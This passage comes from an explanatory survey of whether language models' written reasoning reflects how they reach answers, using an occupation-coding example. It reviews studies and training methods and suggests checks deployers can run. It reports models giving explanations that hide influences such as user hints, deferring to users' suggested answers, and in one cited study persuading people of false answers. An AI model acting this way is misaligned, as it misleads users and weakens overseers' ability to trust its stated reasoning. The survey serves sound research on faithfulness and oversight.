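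An edit can also change the answer without explaining much. If a model rewrites the whole data scientist advertisement as a statistician's, a new code is to be expected, but a reader still doesn't know which duty mattered. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, therefore also measured whether the edits were minimal. They used simplified datasets with fewer than 2,000 possible inputs each, such as every combination of a person's age and education. They asked a model about every input to find the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

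When researchers simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always wrote one that changed their answer, but the edit was usually much larger than necessary. To make a house cost more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave it the maximum area and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors in 46% of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, the models usually changed too little. On the income questions, the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and datasets, only 14.9% of edits both changed the answer and were minimal.

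The models' predictions were stable enough for the task. Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question in 91.4% of cases. The models seem to fail because they have trouble predicting their own answers. In 30 reasoning texts from a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the researchers found no explicit attempt at such a prediction, and telling the model to try raised its success rate by less than 2 points. The smallest model in the study has 27 billion parameters, and general ability showed no clear link with success, so the results don't show how small models would compare. But small models often fail even the easier test of changing their own label.

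These failures are compatible with the positive simulatability gains. If a model cites a patient's age, a predictor can guess that a much younger patient would get a different answer, but naming the exact age at which the answer changes is much harder. In the occupation example, "programming suggests a data scientist" may help predict the model's behaviour even though "without Python I would have chosen a statistician" could easily be false.

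### Why studies disagree about size

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, made the broadest comparison of model sizes, testing 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, 41 of them instruction-tuned. They inserted a random word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the word. In one example, a text described people outside a building, and the model had to judge whether it followed that an older man was outdoors. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", Qwen2.5-72B switched from almost certain that the text left this open to 93.8% confident that it followed, but its explanation did not mention "greyish".

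Counting only mentions of influential words would reward a model for repeating the entire question every time, so Siegel and colleagues also count mentions of words that had no effect. Suppose 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer, and the explanations mention 12 of those 20 but also 16 of the other 80. The correlation between whether a word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it is 0.36. If only 5 of the 100 words change the answer and the explanations mention the same share of each group (3 of 5 and 19 of 95), the correlation drops to 0.21, although the explanations are no less informative.

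Their other measure, F-AUROC, avoids this problem. For a single prompt it reduces to

$$\text{F-AUROC}=\frac{1+m_{\text{influential}}-m_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

where each *m* is the share of words of that kind that the explanations mention. Both cases above give (1 + 0.6 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.7, and mentions that carry no information give 0.5. The researchers combine prompts that ask for shorter and longer explanations, so that a model does not lose points merely for being brief. Within each family, larger models did better on every measure.

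Lanham and colleagues reported the opposite trend, mostly by comparing models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, but they measured a different property. Siegel and colleagues call it causal faithfulness, meaning that the answer depends on the written reasoning. They instead tested explanatory faithfulness, meaning that the explanation reflects how the model decided.

As a model grows, it can rely less on the steps it writes while getting better at identifying which duties affected its choice. A 14B model might recognise a data scientist without any written steps, so editing Step 2 wouldn't change its answer, and still correctly name the duties that mattered. A 1.7B model might depend on every step it writes, including wrong ones, but be unable to tell which duty led to them.

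There is some evidence that the need for written steps declines with model size, even among small models. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) reran Qwen3 models many times from each point in their solutions to maths problems. The share of solutions in which the model was already likely to reach the right answer from the first step onwards rose from 25% for the 1.7B model to 39% for the 8B model. This increase accounted for most of the larger models' better results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues expect explanations to affect answers less often as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

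Explanatory faithfulness does not rise steadily with size either. In the simulatability results, the Qwen 3 models improved with each increase in size, but the Gemma 3 models stopped improving after 4B and the closed models showed no clear trend. Part of Qwen 3 0.6B's low score also has little to do with its explanations. The model gave the same answer to almost every question in a dataset, so a predictor could learn a lot from seeing one answer. Against a baseline in which the predictors did not see that answer, Qwen 3 0.6B had the largest gain in its family instead of the smallest.

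Model size is therefore a reasonable guide only at the bottom of the range. Explanations from a 1B model are likely to be less informative than those from a 4B or 8B model, but this doesn't show whether the larger model will follow its own written eliminations.

### Whether readers can see which steps mattered

*Mind the Gap* (2025) examined models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that their explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully match the models' decisions, so a reader who finds Step 3 convincing may still be wrong about its importance to the decision.

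Du and colleagues tested whether the text of a step reveals how important it was. They define a step's importance as its advantage, the change it makes to the probability that the model reaches the answer it originally gave:

$$A=P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{text including the step})-P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{text before the step})$$

To estimate these probabilities, they had the model continue 50 times from each point. They counted a step as consequential if it clearly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In one geometry solution, the model made two remarks that look equally important in the text. The first, that it might have made an error in the problem setup, had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

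Only 1.8% of the steps Qwen3-1.7B wrote were consequential. Du and colleagues asked language models to judge which steps these were, and scored their rankings on a scale where random guessing gets about 0.02 and even a perfect judge would get only about 0.5 to 0.6, because the estimates are noisy. The best untrained judge reached about a ninth of that maximum. Judges trained for the task scored 0.28 to 0.30 on solutions with a wrong final answer, but only 0.07 to 0.10 on those with a right one.

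Wrong solutions may be easier to judge because the step that matters is often the one that states the answer. Judging right solutions is more like seeing the correct code, 15-2051, and wanting to know which elimination led to it. The judges in this experiment were language models, but people did little better in Tutek and colleagues' unlearning study, where human ratings of the steps correlated only weakly with the steps' effects.

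An answer can depend on a step even when that step's advantage is zero. If a model would write "I keep 15-2" in every continuation anyway, the step adds nothing to the probability of 15-2051, but changing it to 15-1 might still change the answer. An editing test can detect this dependence because it shows what the model does with a different step, whereas the advantage only shows at which steps the answer was still undecided.

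### How explanations affect people's decisions

A person may use an explanation to decide whether to accept a model's answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied this in three experiments with university students in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Large closed models wrote the text explanations.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap of the image. The explanation did not improve accuracy (p = 0.960), but it raised the students' confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale (p = 0.010). In the second experiment, 100 students solved similar puzzles in five groups. The four groups that saw the AI's answers all did much better than the group that didn't,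 but adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities made no significant difference.

The third experiment used logic questions from the US law school admission test and had a very different result. Each of the 80 students answered ten questions, six of which the AI got right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Students' accuracy | Accepted right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
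| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The students who read the AI's explanations were more accurate than each of the other groups (p < 0.001) and were the only group to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They also corrected the most errors, 38 of a possible 80, compared with 22 in the group that saw only the answers. The paper prints the same test statistic for the overall differences in accuracy and in corrections, so one is probably a copying mistake.

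Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a written problem, but the experiments also used different models, so they can't isolate the cause. The students could check each argument against the question. Similarly, someone reviewing occupation codes could check a claim about the SOC definition of statisticians and might catch a wrong code. The check would work whether or not the model had used the definition, so the students' success isn't evidence that the explanations were faithful.

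The benefit may also depend on how the interface presents the reasoning. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues gave 559 people similar logic problems and found that they performed as well with the answer alone as with a summary of the model's reasoning.

In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded people about science questions even when arguing for false answers. When participants got outside feedback, they relied less on a model that had been unhelpful before, though the adjustment was far from perfect. Those who noticed that a model was unreliable could not tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

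## Ways to make the stated elimination the one that decides the answer

Readers can rarely tell from a finished justification which steps decided the answer. Developers can build a system in which each elimination restricts what the model may answer next, or they can train the model to rely on its written steps and report what influenced its answer.

### What separate calls guarantee

Making a separate call for each level guarantees an accurate record of which branches were dropped, but not that the model's stated reasons for dropping them are accurate. In *LLM-guided Hierarchical Search for End-to-end Reasoning Intensive Retrieval* (2025), a model scores the branches of a document tree to decide where to search next, and the paper presents the model's written reasoning for one decision as a "glass box" view. The scores steered the search, but the written reasoning may not have produced the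 scores.

Yoshimura and Kashima measured the cost of separate calls with gpt-4o-mini. The table shows their results for product reviews, which have 6 labels at the top level, 62 at the second and 309 at the third.

| Prompt | Right leaf, no examples | Input tokens | Right leaf, 20 examples | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, leaf labels only | 25.7% | 1,337 | 39.2% | 3,425 |
| One call, complete paths | 49.1% | 3,354 | 53.2% | 5,575 |
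| Separate call for each level | 43.6% | 511 | 49.0% | 6,473 |

Without examples, separate calls used the fewest tokens because each prompt lists only a few labels. With 20 examples, they used the most because every call needs its own examples. They were also somewhat less accurate than a single prompt with complete paths.

A top-level prompt also doesn't show what each branch contains. On research abstracts, separate calls without examples found the right top-level field 61.6% of the time, while having the model pick a leaf directly and then looking up its parent found it 67.7% of the time. On product reviews, separate calls did better, at 84.7% versus 63.7%, so the better method depends on how clear the top-level labels are.

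### Recovering from an early mistake

With separate calls, a wrong first choice is final, and letting the model reconsider may not help much. In *Follow My Lead* (2025), three large closed models identified logical fallacies correctly 42% to 44% of the time when they chose directly, but only 25% to 26% of the time when they went through three levels. The models could revise earlier choices but rarely did, and usually picked an option consistent with those choices.

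A program can keep several branches open instead. In beam search, it keeps the few highest-scoring branches at each level. Take the advertisement with the hiring manager's remark, which raised group 13 (business and financial operations) to 55% and left group 15 at 42.5%. The remaining numbers are invented:

| Branch | Share within its parent | Score for the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| 13-1 | 60% | 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 |
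| 13-2 | 40% | 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 |
| 15-2 | 90% | 0.425 × 0.90 = 0.38 |
| 15-1 | 10% | 0.425 × 0.10 = 0.04 |

A program that keeps two branches continues with 15-2 and 13-1. If the model then gives data scientists 80% under 15-2 and market research analysts 50% under 13-1, the final scores are 0.31 and 0.17, and the program returns data scientists (15-2051). A program that keeps only the best branch at each level would return market research analysts. Keeping two branches takes five model calls instead of three.

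The justification has to change as well. The program kept groups 13 and 15 until the end and then compared two complete paths, so the first-level justification "I keep group 15 and drop the other major groups" would lead to the right code but misreport the process.

A search that keeps several branches can still discard the right one. *BEAR* (2026), which studies recommendation systems that generate an item's name token by token, found that beam search discarded most of the relevant items that ranked near the top by overall probability. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) makes keeping several branches optional and compares the survivors only if they end in different answers, which limits extra calls to the cases that need them.

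Other systems try to repair or prevent the mistake within a single path. *KG-HTC* (2025) adds some labels from outside the chosen branch to the next prompt, so a dropped branch can return. *HCRE* (2026), which classifies relations between people or things mentioned in different documents, verifies the prediction at each level before moving down. This check reduced the share of errors that came from a mistake at a higher level.

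### Hiding the question from the deciding step

A developer can also make the stated reason matter by hiding everything else from the call that makes the choice. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, built an early system of this kind from fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters, whose weights DeepMind did not release. Each problem came with a list of facts, and the system worked as follows:

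1. A selection model reads the question and picks facts from the list by their labels, so it cannot invent any.
2. An inference model sees only the selected facts, not the question, and writes what follows from them. The program adds this conclusion to the list.
3. A third model decides whether the latest conclusion is enough to answer the question. If not, the first two steps repeat.
4. For multiple-choice questions, the third model then picks the option closest to the conclusion, again without seeing the question.

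To test whether the answers depended on this reasoning, the researchers gave their system facts from a different problem. Its accuracy on science questions fell from 72.4% with the right facts to 9.4% with the wrong ones. A model that wrote its proof and answer in one text still got 30.0% right with the wrong facts, so it could often answer without the right facts. Beam search raised accuracy on five-step logic problems from 38.4% to 63.4%.

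Creswell and Shanahan call reasoning faithful if the computation mirrors the rules of logical validity, and they acknowledge that they cannot guarantee each inference is correct. The selection model also receives the question, so it could pick facts that support an answer it is already biased towards, and the trace would not reveal this.

For the job advertisement, one call could copy out the main duties and a second could choose between 15-1 and 15-2 from those duties alone. If the first call passes on only "build models that predict which customers will leave", the second has no other information about the job, so the stated duty decides the choice. However, the hiring manager's remark could still affect which duties the first call copies, and the second call can't use any duty the first leaves out.

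### Answering smaller questions separately

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested a looser version of this idea on one large closed model. The model split a question into subquestions, answered them, and used the answers to choose an option. In one version, it did all this in a single text. In the other, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a separate call without seeing the original question.

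| Result | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering each subquestion in a separate call made the answers depend more on the written reasoning and reduced the influence of the user's suggestion, but it lowered accuracy by about four points. Using subquestions without separate calls did not reduce the suggestion's influence. Radhakrishnan and colleagues read the outputs and found subquestions that made no sense without the original question, which may explain some of the lost accuracy. The final call still included the original question, which may be why the suggestion still had some influence.

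No known study from 2025 or 2026 repeats this comparison on small open models. Hernandez and colleagues' graph experiment comes closest, because a program carried out each move a small model chose. However, the experiment measured the paths but not the reasons for them.

### Training the answer to depend on the steps

Training can change how a model uses its own text without changing the prompt. In *LIFT*, Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three small instruction-tuned models to rely more on their written steps. For each model, they took 1,000 questions from six datasets covering maths, science and general knowledge, and had the model write out its reasoning. A program then replaced one step with an irrelevant fact from a similar field, reworded to match the style, and the model continued from there. The step's score is how much the log-probability of the original answer dropped.

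The researchers kept continuations with scores from 0.5 to 8. Below that range, the model had usually ignored or corrected the replacement, and above it the text was usually incoherent. They then trained the model on these continuations. For a single example, the quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\sum_t \omega_t\,(\ell_t+\beta D_t)}{\sum_t \omega_t}$$

Here *ℓ* is the model's prediction error on token *t*, *D* measures how far its predictions have moved from those of the original model, and *β* sets how strongly training discourages this. The weight *ω* is zero up to and including the replaced step, so the model learns to continue from irrelevant facts without learning to write them. Later tokens get more weight if the score was high.

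The table compares the trained models with versions trained only to give correct answers. Both wrote out their reasoning.

| Model | Maths: drop | Maths: accuracy | Yes-or-no questions: drop | Yes-or-no questions: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 50% → 41% | 0.07 → 0.72 | 77% → 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 90% → 87% | 0.09 → 0.45 | 87% → 91% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 90% → 90% | 0.03 → 0.58 | 87% → 86% |

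A drop of 0.07 lowers the answer's probability by about 7%, while a drop of 0.72 roughly halves it. Part of the gain may come from comparing against a model trained on answers alone, since that training could make a model rely less on its reasoning. The paper reports no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral's accuracy on maths fell by more than the printed margins of error allow.

The method also partly works against its own aim. To preserve accuracy, Swaroop and colleagues add the correct answer after many of the disrupted continuations, which teaches the model to answer correctly despite bad reasoning. When they left this out, Qwen3-8B's drop on maths grew to 3.14, but its accuracy fell to 39%.

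In one example, a reader might see little of the change that training made. Qwen3-4B was asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast dance music, at a funeral. It wrote that the music is upbeat and funerals are sombre, and answered yes. Replacing any of these steps had no effect on the answer. After training, the model gave much the same argument, but replacing a step now produced a drop of about 3.

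LIFT therefore improves faithfulness in the sense that the answer depends on the text. It would probably make a model more likely to follow an edited Step 2, but it does nothing to make the model's stated reason for choosing 15-2 match the real one. It could also make small models copy errors even more often than they already do.

### Training the model to report its influences

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, addressed the other sense of faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning reveals what affected the answer. They gave models two-option questions with a hint, such as the user's opinion. A second model read the reasoning and predicted what the first model would answer without the hint. If the prediction was wrong, the first model had up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning to state the hint's influence. Training then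 made the successful rewrite more likely and the original reasoning less likely.

They used 1,000 training questions and six kinds of hint, and tested the models on six other kinds as well. Their main score, the G-mean, also penalises false confessions:

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times\text{specificity}}$$

Recall is the share of influential hints that the simulator detects from the reasoning. Specificity is the share of hints with no influence that it correctly dismisses. If a model attributed every answer to the hint, recall would be 100%, but specificity would be zero, and so would the G-mean.

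On exam questions with unfamiliar hints, training raised the score from 35% to 61% for Qwen3-4B, the only small model tested, and from 35% to 70% for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Asking the large model for more faithful reasoning helped much less, even when the prompt described the test. On questions about whether one statement follows from another, training raised gpt-oss-120b's recall from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

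The training does not remove the influence. In one case, gpt-oss-120b was judging whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and the user suggested it was not. After training, the model argued that eating it was wrong, wrote that it would adjust its answer to the user's view, and answered that it was not wrong. For the job advertisement, a similar result would be "I keep group 13 because the hiring manager sees this as a business post". The reason would be poor, but the model would be reporting it honestly.

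Hase and Potts also tested hints against an option, such as a comment in the prompt that marks it as incorrect. These results are the most relevant to elimination, and training helped little. It raised the 235-billion-parameter model's score only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option. After such training, a model's explanation might give the reason it kept 15-2 but still leave out the reason it dropped 15-1. The gains were also small, about 2 points at most, when the researchers replaced the hints with varied changes to the questions.

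### Training each step to match the source text

*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in a third sense, counting a step as faithful if the supplied text supports it. Its method, FaithRL, uses reinforcement learning to train small models that write long reasoning before answering questions about a passage. The model generates several responses, and training favours those with higher rewards.

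A separate model checks each sentence of the reasoning against the passage. If the final answer is wrong, every sentence gets a reward of −1. If it is right, supported sentences get +1 and unsupported ones −1, with deductions for repetition, because the model being trained could otherwise collect rewards by writing true but useless sentences. The program also cuts the text at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue from there, so that training can compare the original continuation with the new one.

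The researchers trained three models on 8,000 questions. The table shows averages over five test sets. "Supported" is the share of final answers that a judge model found supported by the passage, and "accuracy" measures overlap with the reference answer.

| Model | Supported: original | Supported: answer-only reward | Supported: FaithRL | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: answer-only reward | Accuracy: FaithRL |
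|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% | 44.9% | 38.7% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3% | 80.0% | 83.5% | 60.2% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1% | 81.8% | 91.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 73.7% |

Rewarding only the final answer made the DeepSeek model's reasoning worse on news articles, even though its answers became better supported. Nie and colleagues explain that this reward reinforces every sentence before a right answer, including false ones. With FaithRL, the share of unsupported sentences before right answers on these articles fell from 21.0% to 7.5%.

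In the occupation example, training with FaithRL would discourage the reason "the job involves keeping accounts", because the advertisement does not mention accounts. It would reward "the job involves programming" whether or not programming affected the choice. FaithRL therefore makes the stated reasons more accurate about the advertisement, which is useful to a reader, but it does not test whether those reasons affected the model's choice.

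### Rewarding the right label at every level

von Klinski and Schall (2026), in *TaxonRL*, trained a small model on a task with a hierarchy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B looked at two photographs of birds, wrote down their orders, families and genera, and then judged whether the birds belonged to the same species. The reward combined three parts:

$$r=0.4\,r_{\text{format}}+0.3\,r_{\text{answer}}+0.3\,r_{\text{labels}}$$

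The last part of the reward is the share of intermediate labels the model got right. With it, the model judged 91.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 89.8% when training rewarded only the final judgement. The test set has about 475 pairs, so the difference is about nine pairs. Accuracy rose more for chimpanzee faces, from 78.6% to 87.4%, with age groups as the intermediate labels.

Von Klinski and Schall argue that the written steps cause the model's decisions, citing the correlation between correct labels and correct answers. A correlation cannot show this, because an easy pair of photographs could make both the labels and the answer correct. They did not edit any labels to see whether the answer changed.

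The mismatches also don't show whether the model ignored its genus labels. For pairs of the same species, the genus labels were right 74.2% of the time and the final answer 88.2%, so at least 14% of these pairs had a right answer after a wrong genus label. But the model may have given both birds the same wrong genus, and then the labels would still support the answer "same species".

A reward for correct SOC groups would have the same limitation. A model could first identify the occupation as data scientist, then write its groups, 15 and 15-2, and still receive the reward, much as Maltoni and Ferrara's small model worked backwards from the leaf.

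### Checks a deployer can run

Someone who uses a small model to classify advertisements can run several checks without retraining it or reading its internal states. Turning off random sampling makes the runs easier to compare.

The first requirement is a log that contains, for each level, the full prompt, the options in the order shown, and the model's exact reply. If the program replaces unlisted labels, as Yoshimura and Kashima's did, and the log keeps only the replacement, it will show a choice the model did not make.

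The deployer can then repeat each call with the options in a different order. If the model picks whichever of 15-2 and 15-1 comes first, the order decided the choice, not the stated reason that "the main task is modelling". The worked examples in a prompt need a similar check. Radhakrishnan and colleagues made "A" the right answer in every example and never saw their model mention the pattern. The pattern had little effect on accuracy when the model reasoned first, but it might affect a small model more.

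Next, the deployer can change one level and rerun the rest. If the model writes all its steps in one text, this is the editing test from earlier, with Step 2 switched to 15-1 and an irrelevant remark as the control. If each step is a separate call, forcing the program into 15-1 will always produce a code under 15-1, so the code is uninformative, but the stated reasons may be informative. If they are as confident for "computer programmer" as they were for "data scientist", their confidence doesn't indicate whether the branch was right. A better test of a stated reason is to delete the duty it cites from the advertisement and repeat that call.

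Finally, the deployer can ask for the code without any reasoning. If the answer is the same for nearly every advertisement, the written steps are probably not needed to reach it, although they may still describe the choice accurately. The LIFT experiments suggest this comparison is informative but unreliable. Without reasoning, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 50% to 8% on maths but only from 77% to 72% on yes-or-no questions, where replacing a step also had little effect. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the same yes-or-no questions fell from 87% to 40%, even though replacing a step hardly affected its answers either. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model may have had trouble with the answer format. The deployer should therefore read some of the direct answers before drawing conclusions from the totals.

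For 100 advertisements and three levels, the original run takes 300 calls. Reversing the options at every level takes another 300, and deleting one cited duty and asking for direct answers take 100 each. The total is 800 short calls, which a small model can handle on a single machine.
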